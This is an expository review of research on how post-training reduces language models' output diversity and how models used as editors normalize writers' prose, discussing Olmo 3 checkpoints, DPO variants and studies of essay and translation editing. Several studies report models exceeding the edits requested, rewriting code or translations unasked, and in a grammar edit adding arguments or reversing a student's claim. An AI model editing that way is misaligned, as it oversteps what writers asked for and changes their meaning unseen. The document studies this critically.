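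This shift toward dense, noun-heavy prose fits the register account better than the simple hypothesis. But "instruction-tuned" here covers all training after pretraining, which for Meta's tuned Llama 3 models included preference training, so this comparison has the same weakness as the one with InstructGPT. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* also found that a base version of Llama 3.1 matched human style best. OpenAI's davinci-002, an older base model, did well too, which the paper attributes partly to its lack of feedback training and partly to the absence of text by earlier models in its training data.

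GPT-4o also used "camaraderie" and "palpable" more than 100 times as often as people did. The typicality argument can explain only part of this. "Palpable" is a likely word after "the tension was", so sharpening would make it more frequent there. But if a base model already chose it 30% of the time, sharpening could raise that to at most 100%, or about 3.3 times as often. To reach 100 times the human rate, the model must also write about palpable tension much more often, or have learned the word from its tuning examples or from raters who liked it.

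*More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) notes that little research has examined how instruction tuning and human feedback affect grammatical variety. It compares older base models with newer tuned ones, so tuning isn't the only difference between them.

### One model at every stage

Checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different points in its training, allow a cleaner comparison. Zhang and colleagues used the checkpoints of Tülu 3, an open model built on Llama 3.1 70B. They asked directly for a piece of creative writing and measured the diversity of the outputs on a scale from 0%, when all outputs have the same meaning, to 100%. Diversity fell from 22.5% in the base model to 5.3% after direct preference optimization (DPO).

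Karouzos and colleagues ran a larger test with Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Its developers released the base model and every later checkpoint for three versions. They trained Think to reason at length, using examples from two other models, and Instruct to answer directly, using a broader set of examples. They trained RL-Zero from the base model with reinforcement learning, without supervised fine-tuning or DPO. The researchers collected 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks and used embeddings to measure how much the outputs differed in meaning. The table shows the change in diversity at each stage in percentage points, with the base model's diversity set to 100%.

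| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Most of the loss of diversity came from supervised fine-tuning, before any training on preferences. DPO then removed another 23 points from Instruct but only 4 from Think, which had little diversity left. In Instruct, DPO had the largest effect on summaries and on reasoning about code. But Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite research in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. Evidently, the stage that matters most depends on the model and the examples.

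The Olmo results don't isolate the effect of human preferences. GPT models judged some of Instruct's preference pairs, and the final reinforcement learning rewarded answers that software could check, such as solutions to math problems. The near-perfect retention in RL-Zero therefore shows that reinforcement learning need not narrow a model's output much, but it doesn't show what would happen if raters rewarded familiar wording.

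In Think's stories, diversity of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20, even though the measure of distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80. Similarly, when models rewrote text, the vocabulary became more varied but the text became more predictable. The judging model rated the tuned models' stories better than the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons, so the training had reduced variety of meaning while improving quality.

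None of these results measures normalization directly. A model that made the same unusual edit all 16 times would score as having no diversity, even though the edit isn't mainstream. Low diversity can also be appropriate, since a writer who wants a spelling check doesn't need 16 different versions.

Researchers disagree about whether post-training destroys variety or only hides it. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changing how a model is used can't fix the problem on its own, because removing the reasoning step from Think restored almost no diversity. But at least some variety survived DPO in Tülu 3. When Zhang's team asked that model for several answers with their probabilities, its diversity was about 15%, roughly two-thirds of the base model's level.

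### Other ways that training narrows output

Preference optimization can favor likely wording even if raters have no bias toward it. *ECHO* (Li, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2026) describes a finding by Ren and Sutherland that when training lowers the probability of rejected wording, the freed probability tends to go to words the model was already likely to use. For example, if a rater rejects an edit because of a factual error, the training could still make the model's usual phrasing slightly more likely.

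Li's team studied a more extreme failure by training 17 base models to rank replies, scoring each reply by its average log probability per token. Fourteen models collapsed, most of them onto a single token. One version of Llama 2 ranked the best reply first 99.5% of the time, but when asked to write, it repeated the meaningless string "textt". Ordinary DPO didn't cause a collapse in their tests, and no company would release an editor this broken. But the experiment still shows that a model can learn to recognize what raters like while getting worse at writing.

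### Can a model be too varied?

Skobelev and colleagues dispute the common view that models always vary too little. They measure variety by the chance that two independent answers to a prompt are the same, which for answers with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on is

C = p₁² + p₂² + …

They divide the model's value by that of the people it is meant to represent:

R = C(model) / C(people)

An R above 1 means the model varies too little, and an R below 1 means it varies too much. If people choose between two words 70% to 30% and the model chooses 84% to 16%, R is about 1.27.

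They tested four small instruction-tuned models on questions from three large surveys and on programming problems. On the surveys, three of the models gave answers that varied too little, with median values of R from 1.6 to 2.9. On the programming problems, where they measured similarity instead of exact matches, the medians ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so at least one model was more varied than the human programmers. Supervised fine-tuning on human answers moved R toward 1 from both above and below.

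The researchers also proved that the difference between the two C values can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence between people's answers and the model's. A model that learns a group's answers accurately must therefore end up about as varied as the group. This suggests that a model fine-tuned on enough real edits by many copy editors would make edits about as varied as theirs. The result doesn't refute the typicality argument, which concerns a different kind of training. Skobelev and colleagues acknowledge that more preference data doesn't remove a bias in the preferences.

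### Training objectives that preserve variety

Lanchantin and colleagues changed which replies DPO learns from. Standard DPO often contrasts the highest-scoring reply with the lowest-scoring one. Their version, DivPO, works as follows:

1. Generate many replies to a prompt and score them with a reward model.
2. Put the replies with scores near the top in one group and those near the bottom in another.
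3. From the top group, choose the reply that is most unusual, for instance the one the model finds least probable.
4. From the bottom group, reject the reply that is least unusual.
5. Train on that pair with the ordinary DPO formula.

DivPO counteracts a preference for the typical by ranking rare replies of good quality above common ones of poor quality. When models invented people, DivPO produced up to 45.6% more varied attributes than DPO. When they suggested keywords for stories, it increased diversity by up to 74.6% while quality stayed similar.

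Other researchers have tried to make variety adjustable. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) adds special tokens to the prompt during reinforcement learning, each of which can lead to a different kind of answer. *PRISM* (2026) trains the model so that users can control how varied its answers are, partly to keep reinforcement learning from exploring variations of the same solution. Mozo Quesada and colleagues describe a narrower method by Paech and colleagues, which suppresses specific overused words and phrases with about 90% effectiveness and less than 1% loss of quality.

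These methods would help an editor only indirectly. A writer who used "gallivanting" wants the model to leave it alone, but a model trained to favor rare wording might replace it with "traipsing". Suppressing overused phrases is more useful because it limits what the model adds, but it does nothing to keep the words already in the draft. An objective designed for editing would have to reward the model for preserving wording that the writer chose on purpose.

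### The missing experiment

The direct way to test whether preference training strengthens normalization would be to have successive checkpoints of one open model edit the same drafts. Karouzos and colleagues ran a similar test, but none of their 15 tasks was editing. Olmo 3 would suit this test because its developers released the checkpoints and the training data.

The writers would tag their deliberate choices first, as in the test outlined earlier. A base model doesn't reliably follow instructions, so it would need a few sample edits in its prompt. The later checkpoints should get the same samples, to keep the comparison fair.

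Researchers could also test the typicality argument itself. For each marked word, they would record the odds of keeping it rather than replacing it, before and after preference training. If the argument is right, these should follow

ln(odds after) = (1 + α/β) × ln(odds before) + [r_true(keep) − r_true(replace)] / β

If the results are plotted for many words, they should fall roughly along a line. A slope above 1 would mean that training had sharpened the model's existing tendencies, making it even more likely to keep words it already tended to keep. If words that started with even odds of being kept ended up with lower odds, training would have favored replacement for some other reason. Adding to the analysis the probability the model gives each word without the draft as input would show whether raters had rewarded generally familiar wording.

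To isolate the effect of human raters, the researchers would need to train two copies of the same fine-tuned checkpoint, one on raters' choices between edits and the other on choices made by the drafts' own writers. A rater sees "gallivanting" as an odd word in somebody else's sentence, but the writer knows whether the joke depends on it.

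## What does it cost in fidelity to what the writer wanted?

Fidelity is how well an edit does what the writer wanted and leaves the rest alone. An edit can have low fidelity even if most readers would say it improves the text. The most detailed evidence comes from Abdulhai and colleagues, who concluded that models change the meaning of writing as well as its style, even when people ask only for small corrections. Their evidence is good for heavy revision but weaker for small corrections than they suggest.

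### How students and models revised the same essays

Abdulhai and colleagues used 86 student essays that argued for or against self-driving cars, as if for the opinion page of a local newspaper. An expert had commented on each draft before the students revised it. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku.

All three models changed the essays more than the students did. When the models were asked simply to revise the essay, the divergence in word counts averaged 0.476 for Claude Haiku, compared with about 0.2 to 0.3 for the students. GPT-5 mini's divergence was above 0.7 on many essays. The table shows other changes under the same request.

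| Feature | Students | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | Usually under 5% | +57% to +90% |
| Pronouns | Usually under 5% | −40% to −60% |
| Determiners, such as "the" | Usually under 5% | −25% to −50% |
| Words with positive associations | Usually under 5% | +37% to +54% |
| Words with negative associations | Usually under 5% | +24% to +38% |

These averages don't show whether a writer would have minded. One student's essay begins by observing that not having to pay attention while driving "is cool", but dying because the car made a mistake is not. "Cool" is a marked choice in a newspaper essay, and the joke depends on the "is" that both halves of the sentence share. The student kept the sentence when revising. GPT-5 mini kept it under only one of the five requests:

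| Request | GPT-5 mini's version of "is cool" |
|---|---|
| Revise the essay | "might sound convenient" |
| "Minimal" edit | "sounds appealing" |
| Revise for grammar | "sounds appealing" |
| Expand on the ideas | "sounds appealing" |
| Finish the essay from its first paragraph | "is cool" |

Changing "is cool" to "sounds appealing" corrected no grammatical error, so under the grammar request it was pure normalization toward edited prose. It also made the grammar slightly worse, because the sentence still ends with "is not", which no longer matches "sounds appealing". The last row shows that the model could copy the sentence. Abdulhai and colleagues chose their sample essays to show a range of voices, so we can't use this essay to estimate how often models make such changes.

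### Authors can change their minds

Another student's essay shows why the second drafts are a poor standard for judging an editor. The first draft weighs the arguments for and against self-driving cars and ends by saying that the writer is wary of them and wouldn't buy one. In the second draft, the student added a clear thesis against popularizing them and new paragraphs on lost jobs and inattentive passengers, which would be badly overstepping for a copy editor.

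GPT-5 mini's general revision of this essay also added a thesis, but a different one. It ended by supporting the "continued development and careful integration" of the technology, though the narrator still wouldn't buy a car. It also blamed the crash partly on "impaired driving judgment", which a writer might not want to publish about a friend. The draft mentions that alcohol can affect drivers in general, but it never says that this driver's judgment was impaired.

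The main comparison is hard to interpret because even the grammar request included the expert's comments. Those comments may have asked for a clearer thesis, which would explain why both the student and the model added one.

When Abdulhai and colleagues ran the grammar request without the comments, the essays' embeddings moved only about a third as far. On one embedding model, the shift fell from 0.033 to 0.012 for Gemini and from 0.042 to 0.013 for GPT-5 mini. So most of the change in the headline grammar result probably came from the comments. But in general revisions, the models added even more emotional language without the comments.

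### A "minimal" edit that asked for a rewrite

Abdulhai and colleagues report that the changes persisted "even when LLMs are prompted to make minimal edits". They say this prompt asked only for necessary corrections. But the prompt printed in their appendix is "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count." This limits the essay's length but not the number of changes.

The results fit the printed prompt better than the description. Claude Haiku's average divergence was higher under the "minimal" request (0.570) than under the general one (0.476). Measured with the embedding model MiniLM, GPT-5 mini's shift was 0.05 under the grammar request, at least 0.24 under the "minimal" request, and about 0.36 to 0.38 under the request to expand the essay. The "minimal" edits were therefore closer in size to expansion than to grammar correction.

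The earlier figures for "minimal" edits, a 31% to 56% fall in pronouns and a 40% to 87% rise in adjectives, come from this request. Unless the appendix misprints the prompt, they should count as evidence about rewriting rather than light editing.

The grammar prompt, "Revise this essay for grammar," did ask for a light edit, but it was loosely worded. *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026) describes earlier research in which GPT models switched between making minimal corrections and improving fluency depending only on the prompt. A stricter prompt might have produced fewer changes than Abdulhai's team found.

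Still, some grammar edits went well beyond grammar. In the essay that begins with "is cool", the student concluded that self-driving cars would be more of a hindrance than a help. GPT-5 mini's grammar edit limited that conclusion to "the near term" and added an endorsement of continued, well-regulated testing. It also inserted an argument about human drivers' split-second decisions. The expert's comments could explain why that argument was added, but a writer who wanted only a grammar check would have to find and remove it.

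Claude Haiku's reversal of the claim about perks and drawbacks, described earlier, also came in response to a request for grammar edits. The edited essay still concludes that America is not ready for self-driving cars, but the reason it gives now contradicts that conclusion. This looks more like a mistake than a deliberate push toward a favorable view, although the edit also added a hopeful phrase about benefiting from the cars.

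Abdulhai and colleagues say that models frequently changed the students' conclusions, but they give examples rather than a count. Writers would need to be much more cautious if models reversed the conclusion of one essay in three than if they reversed one in 86. All three models were their companies' smaller, cheaper ones, so the rate could differ for the models people now use for important documents.

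### Is the meaning preserved or not?

Differences between the tasks explain much of the apparent conflict between these results and Sourati and colleagues' conclusion that rewriting largely preserves meaning. Sourati's team asked models to rephrase a text or fix its grammar, without an expert's comments on its argument. The closest match in the essay experiment is the grammar request without comments, which produced only a small shift in the embeddings.

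The choice of texts also affects the comparison. In a collection of stories on many subjects, almost any rewrite will be closer to its source than to an unrelated story. The 86 essays were all about self-driving cars, so they were already similar to one another before editing.

How faithful the same edit looks depends on how similar other texts in the collection are to each other. Suppose an edited essay has a similarity of 0.85 to its draft. The edit looks very faithful if unrelated texts in the collection have an average similarity of 0.20. But if different students' essays on the same question average 0.80, the edited essay is hardly more similar to its draft than two students' essays are to each other.

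Abdulhai and colleagues put more emphasis on the direction of the changes. They plotted each essay in two dimensions using principal component analysis, which finds the dimensions along which the essays' embeddings vary most. The students' revisions moved in many directions, while the models' revisions moved together into an area that contained no human essays.

This is good evidence that the models' revisions had something in common, but what they shared could be a change in style rather than meaning. If a model replaced casual words with formal ones in every essay, the embeddings might all shift in one direction even if every claim stayed the same.

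Both teams could be right about their measurements, since embeddings can also miss a reversed claim. Models usually keep a text on the same subject but sometimes change what it says.

### What happened when people chose how to use the model

Abdulhai and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they paid 100 native English speakers living in the United States $8 each to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write alone and 55 to write with access to GPT-4o mini, which participants could use however they liked.

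The researchers then divided the 55 by how much they had relied on the model. The 28 light users, including 12 who refused to have it write any of the essay, reported that it had generated less than 40% of their text, and their chat records matched these reports. The other 27 were heavy users. The researchers chose this division before analyzing the results.

The share of essays that took a neutral position was 68.9% higher among heavy users than in the control group. This increase is relative, so if 40% of the control group's essays had been neutral, about 68% of the heavy users' would have been. GPT-4o classified the essays, so the figure depends partly on which essays it labeled neutral.

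Heavy users rated their essays as less creative (p = 0.04) and much less in their own voice (p < 0.001) than the control group did, but were about as satisfied with the result. Light users gave ratings similar to the control group's. *How LLMs Distort & Transform Our Language*, an earlier version of the research, reported the same loss of voice and creativity in a study of 50 users.

Heavy users selected themselves, which weakens this evidence. People without a firm opinion may be more willing to let a model write for them. Suppose 40 of every 100 people have no firm view and would write a neutral essay with or without a model. If 30 of those 40 become heavy users, but only 15 of the other 60 do, then 30 of the 45 heavy users (67%) will write neutral essays, compared with 40% of a control group. That is a relative increase of two-thirds, close to the published figure, even though the model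 changed nobody's position.

Comparing everyone who had access to the model with everyone who didn't would avoid this problem, because access was assigned at random. The effect would look smaller, since many people with access hardly used the model, but we could be more confident that the model caused it.

The transcripts also show that a neutral essay can be what the writer asked for. One heavy user asked for an introduction arguing that people need some money to meet basic needs but that money alone can't bring true happiness, and the model wrote one. Abdulhai and colleagues interpret the rise in neutral essays as a failure to convey people's opinions, but this essay seems to have conveyed the opinion its user specified. The researchers would have had to ask participants for their views before the writing began to know how often the essays misrepresented those views.

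Self-selection also complicates the result on satisfaction. If people who dislike writing were more likely to become heavy users, they might have been much less satisfied without the model, in which case equal satisfaction would be a benefit of using it. The groups were also small enough that a modest difference could have gone undetected.

Heavy users mostly did something closer to commissioning an essay than having one edited. The best example of editing comes from a light user who submitted a draft and asked how to make it clearer. In the draft, the user asked whether the saying that money can't buy happiness was "truly factual", and noted that laughing at a joke with family "requires no capital". In the final essay, the question became "how accurate is this statement?", the joke was gone, and loved ones and nature brought "profound joy without any financial investment".

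All of that new wording came from the model's suggestions. The writer chose to adopt it, but the essay still lost two of its more distinctive phrases. The researchers counted this writer as a light user, so their division between light and heavy use doesn't neatly separate people who kept their own wording from people who didn't.

A third part of the research covered about 9,000 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. For each paper, the researchers compared a review that a detector classified as human with one it classified as model-generated. The generated reviews gave an average score of 4.43, against 4.13 for the human ones, and commented less often on clarity. (The abstract describes the difference in scores as "a full point", but it is 0.3.) This comparison isn't evidence about editing, and nobody knows what the people who submitted generated reviews would have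 written themselves.

### When the request is small and the edit is large

Researchers who study automatic grammar correction call unrequested improvements "overcorrection." *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (Goto, Sakai and Watanabe, 2026) uses the term both for changes that make grammatical text more fluent and for irrelevant remarks that a model adds to its answer. It cites two 2024 studies in which language models improved fluency well but struggled to make only minimal edits.

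The usual tests of minimal correction penalize this heavily. *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) explains that they give precision more weight than recall, because a wrong change is considered worse than a missed error. Precision, P, is the share of an editor's changes that are correct. Recall, R, is the share of the errors that the editor fixes. A common way to combine them is

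F₀.₅ = 1.25 × P × R / (0.25 × P + R)

Suppose a draft has ten errors. A cautious editor fixes six and changes nothing else, so its precision is 1, its recall is 0.6 and its F0.5 score is 0.88. A bolder editor fixes all ten but also makes ten unnecessary changes, so its precision is 0.5, its recall is 1 and its score is 0.56. The cautious editor scores much higher even though it leaves four errors in the text.

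Code is a cleaner test than prose because researchers can know exactly what needed changing. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) introduced controlled errors into correct solutions to 400 programming problems, so that each program had a known minimal repair. Models often fixed the error but rewrote more of the program than necessary. Even strong models such as GPT-5.5 did this, and the extra changes could make the code more complicated.

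Over-editing in code doesn't prove that the same models over-edit prose. But models with high success rates could still make large edits to code, so failure to find the error doesn't explain the over-editing. We also can't assume that over-editing is a weakness of small models that will disappear as they improve.

Translation allows a direct comparison between models and human editors. *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot, 2026) used human translations of 960 English passages into 54 languages, which human post-editors had then revised. Six open models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, received the unrevised translations and a prompt to post-edit each one "if necessary to improve its quality".

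The human post-editors changed 52.2% of the passages, while the models changed 87% to 99%. (Elsewhere the paper gives the human average as 42.8%, which would make the difference larger.) The gap was especially wide for social media posts, where people changed 41% and Google's Gemma 4 31B, one of the more restrained models, changed about 90%.

These figures show how rarely a model left a passage alone, not how heavily it edited, because replacing one comma counts the same as rewriting a paragraph. But random copying mistakes can't explain the result, because the researchers set the models to choose the most likely token every time. Even with "if necessary" in the prompt, the models nearly always altered the passage.

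The changes didn't usually improve the translations, as measured by an automatic error score from 0 (best) to 25 (worst). The original human translations averaged 3.02. Gemma 4 31B improved this to between 2.76 and 2.90, depending on whether it reasoned before answering. The other five models made the average worse, though the smaller Gemma model did so only slightly. The score used the human post-editors' final version as its reference, so it may have penalized some good edits that differed from theirs.

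Marmonier and colleagues also found that people and models differed in which passages they revised. People were slightly more likely to change literal translations, while models were slightly more likely to change free, idiomatic ones. The researchers infer that the models leave literal phrasing alone and single out idiomatic phrasing for revision. If so, this would be a serious problem for fidelity, because translators often take the most care with idiomatic phrasing.

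The evidence for this is weak, however. The correlation was only 0.03 for people and between −0.07 and −0.11 for models. The models left few passages unchanged, so the result depends heavily on what those passages were. Some may have been names or hashtags, which are literal in any translation and leave nothing to edit. When they changed a passage, most of the models made it less literal more often than more literal, just as people did.

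### Do writers want conventional prose?

Some of what looks like a failure of fidelity could be a useful service. The argument for this has several steps:

1. People who ask a model to improve their writing usually want it to succeed with its readers.
2. Readers of most practical writing respond better to conventional prose.
3. Many writers can't easily produce such prose themselves.
4. So a model that normalizes their writing is giving them what they want.

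The first step is hard to dispute for a job application or a scientific paper. It also fits what the astronomers in Saad and Ting's study disclosed about their use of models. It fits a eulogy or a personal story less well, because the writer may care more about sounding like themselves than making a good impression.

The second step has less support than one might expect. In the HelpSteer ratings, people tended to prefer replies to which a base model assigned higher probability, but those replies may also have been clearer. The raters were also judging a chatbot's answers, which readers don't expect to have a personal voice. A better test would show readers two versions of the same person's draft, one with only its errors corrected and one fully normalized, and ask which they would rather receive.

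Nor is a more standard version an improvement for every writer, as the research on Black users' reactions to corrections of their dialect showed.

The third step is strongest for people writing in a second language. A reviewer may mistake an unidiomatic sentence for a confused thought, a risk native speakers don't face in the same way. Human editors are expensive, while a model can revise a paper for very little. Many writers would reasonably accept losing some individuality if the alternative were having readers dismiss their argument.

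Abdulhai and colleagues can't tell us how such writers feel, because their user study admitted only native speakers. They acknowledge that the results may differ for others.

Even if the first three steps are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because a writer may want standard grammar and idiom without wanting a new tone, a softer claim or a different example. A scientist who writes "the result depend of temperature" wants "depends on", but may not want "the findings underscore a significant dependence on temperature", which is also fluent. That longer version scores low on tests of minimal correction, which researchers built from learners' writing.

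The argument supports a narrower claim, that normalization helps writers when it changes features they wanted to make conventional. For a second-language writer, those features may make up much of the text. The argument still wouldn't justify Claude Haiku's reversal of a student's claim, because no writer wants an editor to make them say the opposite of what they meant.

### Does satisfaction show consent?

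Heavy users were satisfied with essays they felt were less their own. The two answers are compatible, although Abdulhai and colleagues call this a "paradox of preferences". Someone writing an essay on an assigned topic for $8 may not care very much whether it sounds like them, but the same person might be upset if a model made their wedding speech sound less like them.

The harder problem is that writers rate their satisfaction with the text as a whole. Suppose an editor makes 40 changes, and the writer values 36 of them at one point each and the other four at minus five points each. The total is +16, so the writer says they prefer the edited version, but it would have been worth 36 points without those four changes. A developer can therefore conclude from a high satisfaction rating that the edit was better than the draft, but not that it was faithful.

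Writers also have to notice a change before they can accept or reject it. When a model returns a new version without marking its edits, an altered claim looks the same as a sentence it left unchanged. The participants in Baumler and colleagues' study who left in words associated with models may have liked them or may not have noticed them, and a satisfaction survey would give the same result in either case.

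A defender of heavy editing can reply that people delegate decisions all the time. An author who hires a copy editor doesn't expect to debate every comma and may accept all the changes without reading them, but we would normally still say the author consented to them.

This is a good reply for the kinds of change the writer expects. An author who delegates punctuation has agreed to punctuation changes, including ones they never see, but not to a new thesis. Human editors and authors can use the published levels of copyediting to agree in advance on what may change, whereas the instruction "improve this" leaves that open.

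The editor then needs a default for how much to change. Editors Canada's default is to negotiate with the client before doing more than they requested. When OpenAI announced canvas in 2024, it said the tool favored rewriting unless the user selected a passage. That is convenient for someone who wants a new version, but anyone who wants a smaller edit has to know to select a passage.

Abdulhai and colleagues propose that a model should produce what the writer would have written with enough time and effort. This standard works fairly well for the students in their study, whose second drafts give some idea of what more effort would produce. It works badly for someone writing in a second language, who may want a sentence they couldn't have written however long they tried. Taken literally, the standard would count that sentence as unfaithful, even though it is the most useful part of the edit.

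A better standard is probably whether the writer would approve each change after seeing and understanding it. This allows a model to supply an idiom the writer didn't know, but rules out an edit that reverses a claim without the writer noticing. The standard is hard to meet, because understanding a change can require the knowledge the writer lacked. A learner of English can easily check whether "is cool" and "sounds appealing" mean roughly the same thing, but may not notice that only one of them is funny.

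This makes it hard to choose a default that suits everyone. For fluent writers, a light edit is the safer response to a vague request, because they can see what is still wrong and ask for more. If the edit is too heavy, they have to compare the versions to find out what was lost. Second-language writers may be unable to spot either the errors a light edit leaves or the changes of tone a heavy one introduces.

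## Can writers keep their own voice when a model edits?

Writers can give the model stricter instructions, revise its version by hand or show it samples of their earlier writing, and developers can restrict what it can change. Each method preserves some of the writer's wording. But researchers have mostly tested these methods on learners' essays or on texts a model wrote from scratch, so it is uncertain how well they would protect an unusual word like "gallivanting" in a finished draft.

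### Telling the model what to leave alone

A general request to preserve the writer's voice helps somewhat, though in van Nuenen's experiment it limited additions more than losses. One likely reason is that the model can simply leave out a flourish, whereas the number of function words depends on how the writer builds each sentence. If a model changes "I was upset because of what he said" to "His remark was upsetting", it removes "I", "because", "of" and "what" just by rephrasing the sentence. To keep the writer's usual rate of such words, the model would have to keep most of the writer's grammar. Contractions are easier to preserve because the model can copy them one at a time, which may be why they returned to about their original rate.

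A writer could list the words and phrases that the model must not change. There seems to be no published test of such lists, although a program could easily check whether each protected phrase is still in the edited text. A list would protect only what the writer thinks to include, so it would probably cover favorite words but miss habits that few people could describe, such as where they put commas.

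The closest evidence comes from grammar correction. *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* compared several prompts on seven models, mostly using essays by learners of English. When the prompt simply asked the models to fix all errors, they made many changes that human annotators had not made. Telling them to make minimal edits and not to paraphrase raised precision but lowered recall by 6 to 22 percentage points.

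The researchers also tried giving the models a list of 25 kinds of error they were allowed to correct. When the prompt already included sample corrections, the list improved the results for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but worsened them for GPT-5.4 and three cheaper commercial models. Such a list might not protect dialect either, since a model could treat "needs washed" as a wrong verb form.

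Unexpectedly, models changed less when they received many sentences at once. Gemini 3.1 Pro left 34% of sentences untouched when it received them one at a time and 51% when it received them in batches of 120. The researchers suggest that a model gives less attention to each sentence in a large batch, but they didn't test this explanation. Models also left more awkward phrasing in place in larger batches, as measured by an automatic fluency score. The sentences in a batch were unrelated, so it isn't clear whether a model would also edit a long letter more lightly than a short one.

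### Restricting what the model can change

Software can also filter the edits after the model makes them. Goto and colleagues had a model correct each sentence eight times and kept only the changes that recurred in a set number of the versions. They reasoned that a missing article has one obvious correction, while a sentence has many possible stylistic rewrites.

Voting could protect "needs washed" by accident. If five of the eight versions have "needs washing" and three have "needs to be washed", neither change passes a threshold of six. But if the model replaces "go gallivanting" with "go out" all eight times, the change passes. Voting removes only a model's erratic changes, so it doesn't remove a consistent pull toward conventional wording, which many writers worry about.

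The table shows how three restrictions affected precision and recall. The tests used different texts, so the rows can't be compared with one another. The recall figures for Gemini are calculated from its precision and F₀.₅ scores.

| Restriction | Model | Changes that were correct | Errors fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction not to paraphrase | Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% → 70% | 51% → 31% |
| Voting among eight versions | Llama 3.1 8B | 20% → 38% | 62% → 33% |
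| Best prompt, with sentences in batches | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53% → 82% | 74% → 66% |

In all three cases, the model made fewer unwanted changes but missed more errors. The increase in missed errors was smallest with the best prompt for Gemini, which listed in plain language what to fix and what to leave alone, and gave five examples, one of which needed no correction. Voting also requires producing eight versions of every sentence.

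Developers can instead train a model to make minimal corrections. *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* did this with Gemma 2, an open Google model, by gradually raising the share of training sentences that needed no edit. Earlier teams had often removed such sentences, which left their systems with fewer examples of text to leave alone. The trained model's precision was also 82% on the test used for Gemini, so a careful prompt can now come close to training for minimal edits. Liang and colleagues used a form of preference optimization that rewards individual edits instead of whole replies.

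These systems were trained on annotators' corrections of other people's writing. They can learn to leave standard English alone, but they may still treat a dialect form or a deliberate fragment as an error. The scores don't account for the writer's own judgment.

Limiting the number of changes would be simpler, but a limit of five would leave at least half the errors in a draft that had ten, and the model could still use one of those changes on "gallivanting". It also wouldn't reliably prevent damage to the meaning, because Claude Haiku reversed the student's claim about perks and cons by changing only a few words.

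Tracked suggestions let the writer decide on each edit. *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2024) describes an earlier system of this kind, InkSync, in which a model proposes edits that the user can apply in the document. It improved accuracy and efficiency compared with an ordinary chat interface. However, reading every suggestion takes time, and a second-language writer may not be able to judge them all.

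Tracking changes also works better when the edits are small. If a model proposes a comma and a new verb separately, the writer can accept one and reject the other, but if it replaces the whole sentence, the writer has to accept both, reject both, or edit the sentence by hand.

### Revising the model's version by hand

Baumler and colleagues tested how well people can put their own style into a model's text. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran the study with 81 people fluent in English. Each participant chose six kinds of writing in which personal style mattered to them, such as wedding vows, apologies and eulogies. Participants wrote two of the texts alone. For each of the other four, they gave OpenAI's o4-mini some details, then spent at least two minutes revising its draft of about 150 words to sound like themselves.

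The researchers measured style with LUAR, an embedding model trained to place texts by the same author close together. On the tasks where participants rated personal style most important, revision had these average effects:

| Similarity of the text to | Before revision | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| The participant's unaided writing | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Text by the model | 0.73 | 0.69 |

Across all tasks, participants shifted the texts toward their own style by a medium amount (g = 0.55, where g is a version of Cohen's d adjusted for small samples). The texts moved more toward the participant's own writing than toward other people's, so participants did more than make them sound generically human. But the revised texts remained much closer to the model's style than to the participants' own (g = −1.43). They were also more like other participants' revised texts than like the same person's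 unaided writing.

Participants apparently didn't notice this. They rated their revised texts and the texts they had written alone as equally representative of their style. They had used five times as many contractions as the drafts, but removed only 23% of the dashes and very few of the less conspicuous words that models favor.

However, LUAR may give weight to things that writers don't care about. One participant never put a space after a comma. When this person added two lines to a draft, its similarity to their writing rose from 0.57 to 0.80. After the researchers corrected the likely typing errors in those lines, the similarity fell to 0.70. Part of the similarity therefore came from likely errors that a light edit would remove, quite possibly with the writer's approval.

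The researchers also had only two unaided texts to represent each participant's style, both written for different tasks from the revised ones. This probably made the revised texts seem further from the participants' own styles than they were. But the researchers excluded anyone who never changed a draft, so the results may overstate how much people revise in general.

Most participants preferred to revise a model's draft when writing such texts in future: 58 chose this option, 20 chose writing alone and three chose using the draft unchanged. Participants found writing alone somewhat more effortful. Those who preferred it tended to care more about originality than those who preferred revising, but the two groups didn't differ significantly in how much they cared about style.

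Participants invented the details in their texts, partly to protect their privacy, and nobody received the apologies or heard the vows. Readers who know the writer well might notice traces of the model that the writer missed, but the study didn't include any readers.

Participants in the study started from the model's words, so their task was harder than recovering their own voice after an edit. Writers who start with their own draft can copy a lost phrase back from the original, though they still have to compare the two versions to find what is missing.

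### Giving the model samples of earlier writing

If a model could learn a writer's style from older texts, the writer might not have to do this work. The usual method is to put a few samples in the prompt. Gupta and Ishihara (2026) tested this method in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, using six models available in January 2026. They gave each model three product reviews by one person and asked for a review of a different kind of product in the same style. They chose 100 reviewers whose writing was unusually consistent, which should have made imitation easier.

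Only Gemini 3 Pro had much success. By LUAR's measure, 32.5% of its reviews were close enough to the samples to pass as the same person's work. The figure was 2.5% for Claude Opus 4.5, 1.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast, and zero for DeepSeek 3.2 and two versions of GPT-5.2.

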